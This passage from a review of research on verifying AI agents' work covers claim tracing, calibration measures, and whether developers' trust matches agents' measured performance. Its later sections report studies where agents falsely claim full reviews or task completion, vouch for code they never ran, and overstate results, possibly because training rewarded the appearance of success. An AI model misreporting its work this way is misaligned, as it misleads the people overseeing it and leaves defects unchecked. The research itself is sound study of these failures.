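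Reviewers would have had trouble detecting this kind of selection from the reports. Across this question and three others, agents with opposing outlooks tended to reach different conclusions, yet 86% of their 160 final reports passed the AI review. A majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. Miao and colleagues did expose the bias by randomly reassigning the immigration figures. The two sides still reported opposing effects, though the gap between them fell from 0.020 to 0.008.

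But a low *m*-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong. If most agents forget to remove cancelled orders, the few correct revenue figures will be the unusual ones. Bertran and colleagues raise the related concern that models may share blind spots and never try an analysis that a human expert would consider obvious. The results also depend on the agents and prompts, although Miao and colleagues got similar *m*-values when they repeated the exercise with a different agent and model.

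A list of choices can also leave out the one that matters. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' analyses didn't fit their fixed list of choices, and that in one case an unlisted decision changed the conclusion. Even when the list is complete, it can be hard to tell which choice changed the conclusion. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) explains that analysts often estimate each choice's influence with a regression that assumes the effects add up. Such a regression would miss a case where the handling of guest orders makes no difference if the analysis covers only registered customers but a large difference otherwise.

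The output must also be small enough for a person to use. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to interpret an agent's data analysis. People shown a single extreme result tended to anchor on it and rarely suggested a specific alternative. Those who saw several analyses relied less on the extreme results and ended closer to the middle of the range. Showing nine analyses was not clearly better than showing three, so a manager may get most of the benefit from a few well-chosen alternatives.

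The immigration analyses cost about $100 in total, or $1.68 per agent run. At that price, the 200 runs that Rewolinski and colleagues used for each dataset would cost about $336. That is a small expense for a decision about a national loyalty scheme but far too much for a routine question about last week's sales.

### Tracing each claim to its data

Claim tracing needs only one run. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records where each statement comes from as it works. The software automatically records which data and earlier results went into each calculation. The agent must attach each factual statement to a stored value, and for each conclusion it must name the earlier claims it rests on and give a reason.

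In one example, an agent decides which of three warehouses to restock first. Warehouse A has 120 items and sells 30 a day, so it will run out in 4 days, but a delivery takes 6. Warehouse B has enough stock for 10 days and a delivery takes 4, while warehouse C has enough for 6 days and a delivery takes 3. The agent recommends A because it would run out two days before a delivery could arrive. A reader who doubts this can trace the recommendation back to the two-day gap, then to the division of 120 by 30, and then to the original table.

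Tracing can therefore reveal a number that the agent never calculated, or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the facts cited for it. To measure how well this works, Jin and colleagues had an AI model split each final answer into separate claims and judge whether the recorded evidence supported them. The model found support for 87.6% of their agent's claims, compared with 78.5% for the best of the other agents, whose evidence was an ordinary record of its work.

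Supported claims can still be wrong or useless. When Jin and colleagues left out training on complete analyses, the share of supported claims rose to 95.0%, but accuracy on one set of table questions fell from 73.6% to 6.2%. They write that their check on attached values "enforces provenance, not semantic truth". One of their example reports, on card payments, gives an average fee rate of 54.3%, a figure that traces back to the fee table. No payment company charges merchants anything like that, so the agent probably misread the units.

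At the online shop, tracing would show that no comparison between members and other customers supports the claim that the loyalty scheme increased revenue. A multiverse analysis would show that the revenue figure rises from $400,000 to $460,000 under a looser definition of a returning customer, as long as some of the analyses use the finance team's definition. The Yes and Overlap checks don't apply to that figure, because it doesn't answer a yes-or-no question. If every analysis includes cancelled orders, the results will agree and trace back to a real table, so catching the error still depends on someone knowing that the finance team leaves those orders out.

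## Agents' estimates of their own success

An agent that has repaired the shop's sales page can also say how sure it is that the repair works. If its confidence were usually higher for good repairs than for bad ones, the developer would know which repairs to read closely. This ability to separate good work from bad is called discrimination, though published results often emphasize calibration more.

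### Three measures of confidence

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It gives five of them a 90% chance of success and succeeds on three. It gives the other five a 70% chance and succeeds on one.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the tasks into bands of similar confidence, often ten, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of tasks that succeeded:

ECE = Σ (tasks in band ÷ all tasks) × |success rate in band − average confidence in band|

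In the example, ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.7|, or 0.40. Perfect calibration would give 0.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence *c* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

When an agent states 90% confidence, a failure adds 0.81 to the sum and a success adds 0.01. The average over the ten tasks, called the Brier score, is 0.37, and lower is better. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a change in it could come from either.

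AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination alone. It looks at every possible pair of one success and one failure. In the form used in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), ties get half credit:

AUROC = share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence + ½ × share of ties

Pairing each of the agent's four successes with each of its six failures gives 24 pairs. The agent was more confident in the success in 12 pairs and equally confident in both tasks in 10. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71. A score of 1 would mean the agent was more confident in every success than in any failure, and guessing would give 0.5.

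The next table compares the agent's estimates with two alternatives. One replaces estimates of 90% with 60% and estimates of 70% with 20%, to match how often the agent succeeded on those tasks. The other uses the overall success rate as the estimate for every task.

| Estimates | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70%, as stated | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 20%, rescaled | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
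| 40% for every task | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Rescaling removes the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the tasks stay in the same order. The flat 40% forecast also has no calibration error, but it doesn't help in choosing which task to check. The Brier skill score measures how much a set of estimates improves on that flat forecast. It is 1 minus the estimates' Brier score divided by the flat forecast's, so the rescaled estimates score 1 − 0.20/0.24, or 0.17, and the original ones score −0.54.

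### Before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on three models on 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. For each task, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, so the estimates show how well a model judges the work of another copy of itself.

Before the first agent started work, the second agent could read the task and the code but not run anything. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch. In another version, Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to search for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

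| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

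The agents' ordinary estimates after the work were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Faulty tests may explain part of this gap, since OpenAI's audit found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks were broken, mostly in ways that make good code fail. But even if 30 of these 100 tasks were broken and GPT-5.2-Codex had written good code for all 30, its success rate would be at most 65%, below the 73% it predicted. The same calculation gives at most 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, also below their estimates. Faulty tests would also lower AUROC, because some good patches that deserved high scores would be counted as failures.

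For all three models, the second agent's estimates from before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than its ordinary estimates from afterwards, even though it had less information beforehand. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch distracts the agent from how hard the task is. When the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the second agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work, because the fix depended on the exact name of an internal browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

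The differences between the estimates made before and after the work could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's intervals overlap just as much. A hundred tasks with only 22 to 35 successes are too few to establish a difference of a few points. The difference is in the same direction for all three models, which is suggestive, but three independent results would agree by chance a quarter of the time, and these aren't independent because the models worked on the same tasks.

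Agents usually lowered their estimates as they worked, whether or not they went on to succeed. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, and the drop was slightly larger on tasks it solved (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). A developer who stopped Claude whenever its confidence dropped would have ended runs that were going to succeed at least as often as runs that were going to fail.

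### Looking for bugs

Asking the second agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident. It gave 45% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, down from 72% under the ordinary review. One failed patch added a missing book identifier to the list of fields that a library website retrieves. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still drop the field from the output, and gave it 25%.

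Lowering every estimate of success can improve calibration without helping to distinguish good patches from bad ones, so Kaddour and colleagues compared how far estimates fell for each. The bug search lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates almost equally, by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. A useful review would lower estimates more on bad patches, as happened with Claude (8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones) and Gemini (5 and 18), but neither difference was statistically significant. The bug search also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review.

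Predictions were no more reliable when models agreed. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction (success or failure) on 87% of tasks, and 13% of those shared predictions were correct. After a search for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

### Right on average

Kaddour and colleagues also corrected GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that maps stated confidence to the observed success rate. This cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs.

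Correcting the estimates with a rising curve keeps the tasks in the same order, so AUROC stays at 0.58. The corrected estimates are right on average but still barely help identify the failures. If the scores for good and bad patches form two bell curves of equal width, a developer who reads the 50 lowest-scoring patches out of 100 would find about 35 of the 65 bad ones, compared with 32 or 33 in a random 50.

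So a low calibration error is weak evidence that an agent's confidence can guide checking.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale in code editors. In *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2025) analysed nearly 25 million suggestions from a small code-completion model. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to each token, and compared it with whether developers accepted the suggestion. Developers accepted 26% of suggestions. Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.301 to 0.092. The Brier skill score rose from −0.558 to −0.015, so predicting a 26% chance of acceptance for every suggestion would still have been slightly better.

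Fitting a separate curve to each developer raised the skill score very slightly, to 0.020. Fitting a separate curve to each developer on each project made the results worse where there was little data.

Acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, since developers reject correct suggestions when they have a better idea and accept wrong ones that they later fix. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) judged code by running it and found much the same. Recalibration greatly improved the Brier scores on two benchmarks, but the estimates were barely more accurate than predicting the benchmark's pass rate for every task.

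### Showing confidence to developers

Koohestani and colleagues also interviewed developers about how an editor should display confidence. The developers said that a score alone gave them too little to act on and that they preferred an explanation. The researchers then showed 153 professional developers two designs that used colour instead of numbers. About 51% preferred highlighted lines in newly generated code, 37% preferred a coloured signal beside autocomplete suggestions, and 11% wanted neither. Both designs received a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5.

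The developers judged static pictures, so the survey doesn't show whether either display would help them catch errors. If the score behind the yellow highlights barely separates good code from bad, developers will check the wrong lines, and unmarked lines may look safer than they are. Koohestani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which highlighting the text to which a model assigned the lowest probability did not improve programmers' results.

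### Where confidence works better

Discrimination is sometimes better than it was on SWE-bench Pro. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

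In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row and could decline any of them. It earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. A job with a chance *p* of success earns 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, so it is worth taking only if *p* is above one half. The researchers chose jobs so that each model would succeed on half of them.

The models mostly made sensible decisions given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 barely changed after its failures, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the jobs and made more money, although it became no better at predicting which jobs it could do. Its record of failures made it more cautious in general, much as searching for bugs did for GPT-5.2-Codex.

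Barkan and colleagues also asked agents working on SWE-bench Verified tasks to estimate their own success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models grew *more* confident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues saw with Claude Opus 4.5. Besides using a different model, Kaddour and colleagues got their estimates from a second agent reading the record, not from the agent doing the work. In both studies, more information often failed to improve discrimination. Only four of the ten models that Barkan and colleagues tested showed significantly better discrimination after finishing than after their first step.

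Rabanser and colleagues had each agent rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task, with the full record of its work in view. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, but not on the general assistant tasks in GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

On GAIA, ignoring the answers an agent was least sure of modestly raised accuracy for most models. On τ-bench, this was usually no better than dropping answers at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. Small differences between models on τ-bench mean little, however, because only 26 tasks were used.

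*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes the more favourable view that agents' scores are useful for ranking tasks, though they need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities. The scores may be useful for ranking some kinds of work, but the results on SWE-bench Pro show that this isn't true everywhere. A team would need to measure AUROC on its own tasks before using the scores to decide what to review.

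Researchers are also trying to predict success without asking the agent. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity when it chooses an action. Most users couldn't apply this to the leading commercial models because companies don't give customers access to that activity, as Rabanser and colleagues point out.

### Models released since mid-2026

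There is less evidence on newer models, and it is mixed. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then to estimate their score, from 0 to 100, on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their estimates were only weakly related to their actual scores on each program.

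GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving itself scores in the mid-90s for programs that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it gave itself 86 for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. Underrating is safer than overrating, but it would lead a cautious user to check good work unnecessarily. Even Opus 5 was far too confident about the hardest tasks it failed. Both models guessed about 70 for their attempts to rebuild PHP, a large programming language, but the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

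These results come from small preliminary studies, and each company has since released stronger models. They also concern how much of a task the agent completed rather than the chance that it fully succeeded.

An agent's time estimates can look well calibrated by luck. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to predict about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its predictions look good, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its predictions were about four times too long.

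### False claims of completion

Most users never ask an agent for a probability. They read its final report, which usually says that the work is done.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often agents' reports on their own work are false. The researchers gave 12 models five review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to state what its review had covered. They then compared the report with the record of which files the agent had opened. They were lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

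Even so, agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. The table shows what they reported in those incomplete runs.

| Model | Runs that opened every file | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review | Incomplete runs: didn't mention the gap | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
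| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Agents falsely claimed a full review in 409 runs and opened every file in 366, so fewer than half of their claims of a full review could have been true.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. Requiring agents to share the work with subagents improved coverage, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model.

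These rates probably don't apply to ordinary coding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files with scattered defects because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models.

Admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents create and improve other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for the final version of a program although it had never run that version.

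Many false reports are partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69% of unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. Rerunning the tests wouldn't have revealed the mistake. Other agents said that their code handled a special case when it didn't, or treated one successful step as proof that the whole feature worked.

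### What the laboratories measure and train for

AI companies now track false claims of success by their agents. Anthropic publishes reports called system cards with its new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, the cards for the Claude 5 models include a score for false claims that a task is complete. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding.

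Agents likely make these false claims because their training rewards the appearance of success. If a grader sees only the final report, falsely claiming to have completed a task can score as high as completing it and takes far less work, while honestly admitting failure may score worse than either. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, whose graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether such training caused the false claims in their study.

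OpenAI responded by adding impossible tasks to its training and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came later, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues did not run o3 on the same jobs, so this figure doesn't rule out that the training helped. It may have taught models to admit that a task is impossible, but not that they stopped early on a feasible one.

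Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's report with the full record of its actions, to test models and to judge whether new training has worked. Some claims can be checked this way without an expert or a second opinion from a model. For example, a script can check the log for whether the agent opened a file, but not for whether it understood the contents.

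## Whether people's trust matches measured performance

Agents' estimates of their own success are often unreliable, so developers have to judge for themselves how likely an agent is to succeed. In large surveys, developers report how much they trust AI, but their answers are too general to compare with a success rate.

### What trust surveys measure

For Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 14,304 people said how far they trust the output of AI tools and agents at work.

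| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four rows and reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI, compared with 31% in 2025. Opinion probably didn't change that much. The 87% includes people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks, and a developer who distrusts AI in general could truthfully say she trusts output she can easily verify. The previous year's survey seemed to show the opposite trend, with trust falling from 40% to 29% while use of AI rose from 76% to 84%, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust*. Our World in Data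 points out that respondents also aren't a random sample, since frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), from its DORA research programme on software delivery, reports that 24% of respondents trusted AI a lot or a great deal and 30% trusted it a little or not at all. It's hard to tell whether trust had risen or fallen since 2024, when, according to TechTarget (2025), 39.2% had little or no trust and 87.9% had at least some. Those 2024 figures add up to 127%, so the two groups must overlap, while the 2025 groups don't.

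More than 80% of DORA's respondents said AI had made them more productive, even though their trust in it was limited. These findings are consistent, although Google calls the combination a paradox. Suppose an agent fails on half its tasks, each success saves an hour, and checking each result takes five minutes. Over ten tasks, a developer saves five hours and spends 50 minutes checking, so she gains more than four hours even though she is right not to trust the agent.

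A success rate applies to a particular agent, type of task and definition of success, but a general trust rating usually specifies none of these. Two developers could both say they trust AI when they can easily verify its output, even if one expects it to be right 95% of the time and the other 50%. Their answers reflect how they rely on AI more than how well they think it performs.

Whether someone trusts an agent too much or too little can also depend on how success is defined. In METR's study of merge decisions, agents passed the tests on just over half of the problems, but maintainers would have merged their code on far fewer. A developer who expected a 50% success rate would be slightly too pessimistic if success means passing the tests, and far too optimistic if it means having the code merged. She could check her own trust by writing down how many of her agent's next 20 bug fixes she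 expects to merge unchanged, then counting how many she does.

### METR's trials of speed

The best-known comparison of believed and measured speed is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. In it, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers believed that AI had reduced the time their tasks took by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

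The slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that the agent in the trial had limited capabilities and that developers used it interactively instead of letting it work alone.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the raw results in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

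| Developers | Start of trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the second set of results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

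This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her 10 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to 2 hours each, reducing her total from 100 hours to 60. If she submits only the first five tasks, the trial will find no effect.

METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but other problems make its size hard to determine. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran had trouble saying how long a task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to the no-AI group.

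### Beliefs about speed in 2026

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, from February to April about how much AI helped them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of the work, which should be closer to what an employer cares about, the medians were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise skip. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project.

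Respondents seem to believe what they reported. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access to AI for a month, although METR treats this as weak evidence because the answers varied widely.

METR suspects that the reported gains are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually enthusiastic. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

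In Atlassian's annual survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). By contrast, participants in METR's survey thought their gains had grown from 1.3 times in March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026. The samples and questions differ, but agents improved over that year, so a fall this large suggests reported savings depend on more than how good the tools are.

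METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic that relied partly on a survey of model use. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated self-reports from such surveys.

METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same developers on the same measure. The evidence that developers overestimate their speed by about 40 percentage points therefore comes from 16 people using tools that are now old.

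*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar misjudgement in a much larger group using chatbots for simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, while others did them either with or without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
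| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The actual time saving was small enough to be due to chance. People predicted well how long they would take without AI but underestimated how long they would take with it, perhaps because they overlooked the work of using it. Writing the prompts alone took 49 seconds on average, longer than people had predicted the whole task would take with AI.

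Experience with AI made people's beliefs about its speed less accurate. In another experiment, the researchers had some participants do their first two tasks with AI and others do them alone. The first group then chose AI for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the second, and was more convinced that AI was faster. The size of this error probably doesn't carry over to agents, because the time it takes to type a prompt hardly matters on a task of several hours. But the result is a reason to doubt that people will correct their beliefs just by using agents more.

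All of these studies concern speed, not correctness. A developer could know exactly how much time an agent saves her and still not know which of its changes are wrong. An unnoticed fault even makes an agent look faster, because the developer counts the time saved now but not the repair, which someone else may do months later.

### Predicting which answers will be right

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely an unnamed AI model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw the model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 types of task, from law to arithmetic.

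For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they often generalised as they might about a person. For example, after seeing a model solve an economics problem, people became more confident that it could do a basic sum. Llama-2 (70B), one of the models tested, solved the economics problem but got the sum wrong.

A stronger model can therefore do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. If she concludes that the second model is good at all mathematics, she will also give it single-variable problems, which it will get wrong.

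To measure how well people's expectations fit a model, Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction as

score = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it will, and *α* is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. A person who weighs wrong answers this way should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). That threshold is 50% when *α* is 1 and 99% when *α* is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average, so that perfect predictions would get 1.

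| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, and the lowest when wrong answers counted much more than right ones. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

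The lowest score is weak evidence for that conclusion. At the 99% threshold, the eight scores differ by at most 0.013, and each comes from only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The estimates of *b* also came from a small language model trained to imitate the participants, not from people who had watched GPT-4 work.

The size of the scores is more informative than their order. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so a score near 0.38 implies that people would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This holds for both the weakest and the strongest model. Seeing one answer did very little to help people predict where a model would go wrong.

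People also seem to learn more from failures than from successes. Vafa and colleagues' model, built to imitate the participants, revised its estimate after 46% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. The difficulty of the failed task may matter too. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested whether people would bid less to use an AI tool after it failed on easy tasks than after it failed on hard ones. In an exploratory analysis, difficulty mattered mainly to people who rarely follow news or other content about AI.

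### Trust in agents

These experiments used short questions, which people can judge one at a time. An agent's work may involve hundreds of steps, and a user may see only the final report. Few studies have asked people to predict an agent's success on particular tasks and then checked the predictions.

The experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which 20 professionals analysed the same data, comes closest to testing whether trust matches performance. Participants who trusted AI more felt more confident, engaged and satisfied, and found the work less demanding, but their notebooks were no better than those of other participants. All 20 used the same agent with the same underlying model, so differences in trust couldn't come from differences between agents. If they had reflected skill at using the agent, the more trusting participants should have produced better work.

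With 20 people, the study could easily have missed a modest link. Still, its result fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that people's decisions to delegate to a simulated AI system followed their beliefs about its accuracy more closely than its actual accuracy.

People's statements about delegation can also be a poor guide to their behavior. In Ma and colleagues' study, participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the analysis. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap with chatbots. People said they would use AI for 33% of the simple tasks, but a separate group used it for 47%.

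### The case that people delegate too little

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if people use them more freely, but there are good reasons to take the argument seriously.

Agents have improved quickly, but the experiment by Biswas and colleagues showed that people revise their beliefs slowly. If a new model raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 80%, a developer who still expects 60% may keep supervising work that no longer needs supervision. She may never discover her mistake, because she won't see the agent succeed at tasks she doesn't give it.

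A few memorable failures can widen the gap between people's trust and an AI's measured performance. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical study of how people misjudge AI's capability, cites 2015 experiments in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it perform, even when they had watched it beat a human forecaster. It argues that people often underestimate AI most where working with it would help them most.

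Some restrictions also take time but provide little protection. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands among routine ones, its automated check stopped far more of the dangerous ones than the human testers did. A developer who approves every command herself may therefore be slower and no safer than a colleague who uses the automated check.

Much apparent under-delegation has other explanations. Half the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept some tasks for themselves to understand a problem or practise a skill, which doesn't show how reliable they think agents are. Only 20% of respondents to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, compared with 67% who used it to write code in familiar areas. Mistakes in production can be very expensive, so that caution may be right even with a good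 agent. The capability figures that suggest people delegate too little mostly come from tidy, automatically graded tasks, on which agents do better than they do in ordinary work.

### The case that people delegate too much

People notice only some of an agent's failures, so their experience makes it look better than it is. Suppose an agent fails on 20 of 100 tasks and its user notices 8 of the failures. She will think it succeeded 92 times and trust it accordingly. More experience won't correct her estimate if she keeps missing the same share of failures. Faults that appear late have the same effect, and one study of open-source projects found more corrective maintenance on agents' code than on people's.

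Many safeguards are also weaker in practice than they sound. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers' most common safeguard was requiring approval before risky actions (63%), yet about as many developers often approved at least one type of action without close review.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted pull requests written by agents. Developers who were less central to a project were more likely than core developers to merge agents' work when verification was incomplete. They also used agents for a wider range of tasks, while core developers mostly delegated documentation and tests.

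In the data analysis experiment by Ma and colleagues, participants who delegated more were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Their notebooks were also more complete, so a manager who saw only the notebooks might well prefer the ones with invalid solutions.

Careless approval isn't always over-delegation. A developer who runs an agent in a sandbox may risk little by approving its commands unread. Others may be checking the agent's output instead of its commands, as Wu and colleagues suggest, though checking the output won't undo a deletion. The higher rate of corrective maintenance is only a correlation.

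### How both can be true

The same person can delegate too much and too little, even on a single task. Suppose an agent is repairing the monthly sales page in a sandbox. The developer at the online shop approves every command, then merges the fix because the tests pass. Her approvals take time and protect almost nothing, since the agent is working in a sandbox. But she hasn't compared the page with a hand count of the orders, which would take a few minutes. She would do better to approve fewer commands and check the result more carefully.

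Mistaken beliefs can produce the same mixture across tasks, as with the user who expected the same success rate on small fixes and database migrations. Biswas and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk when one interface handles many kinds of task.

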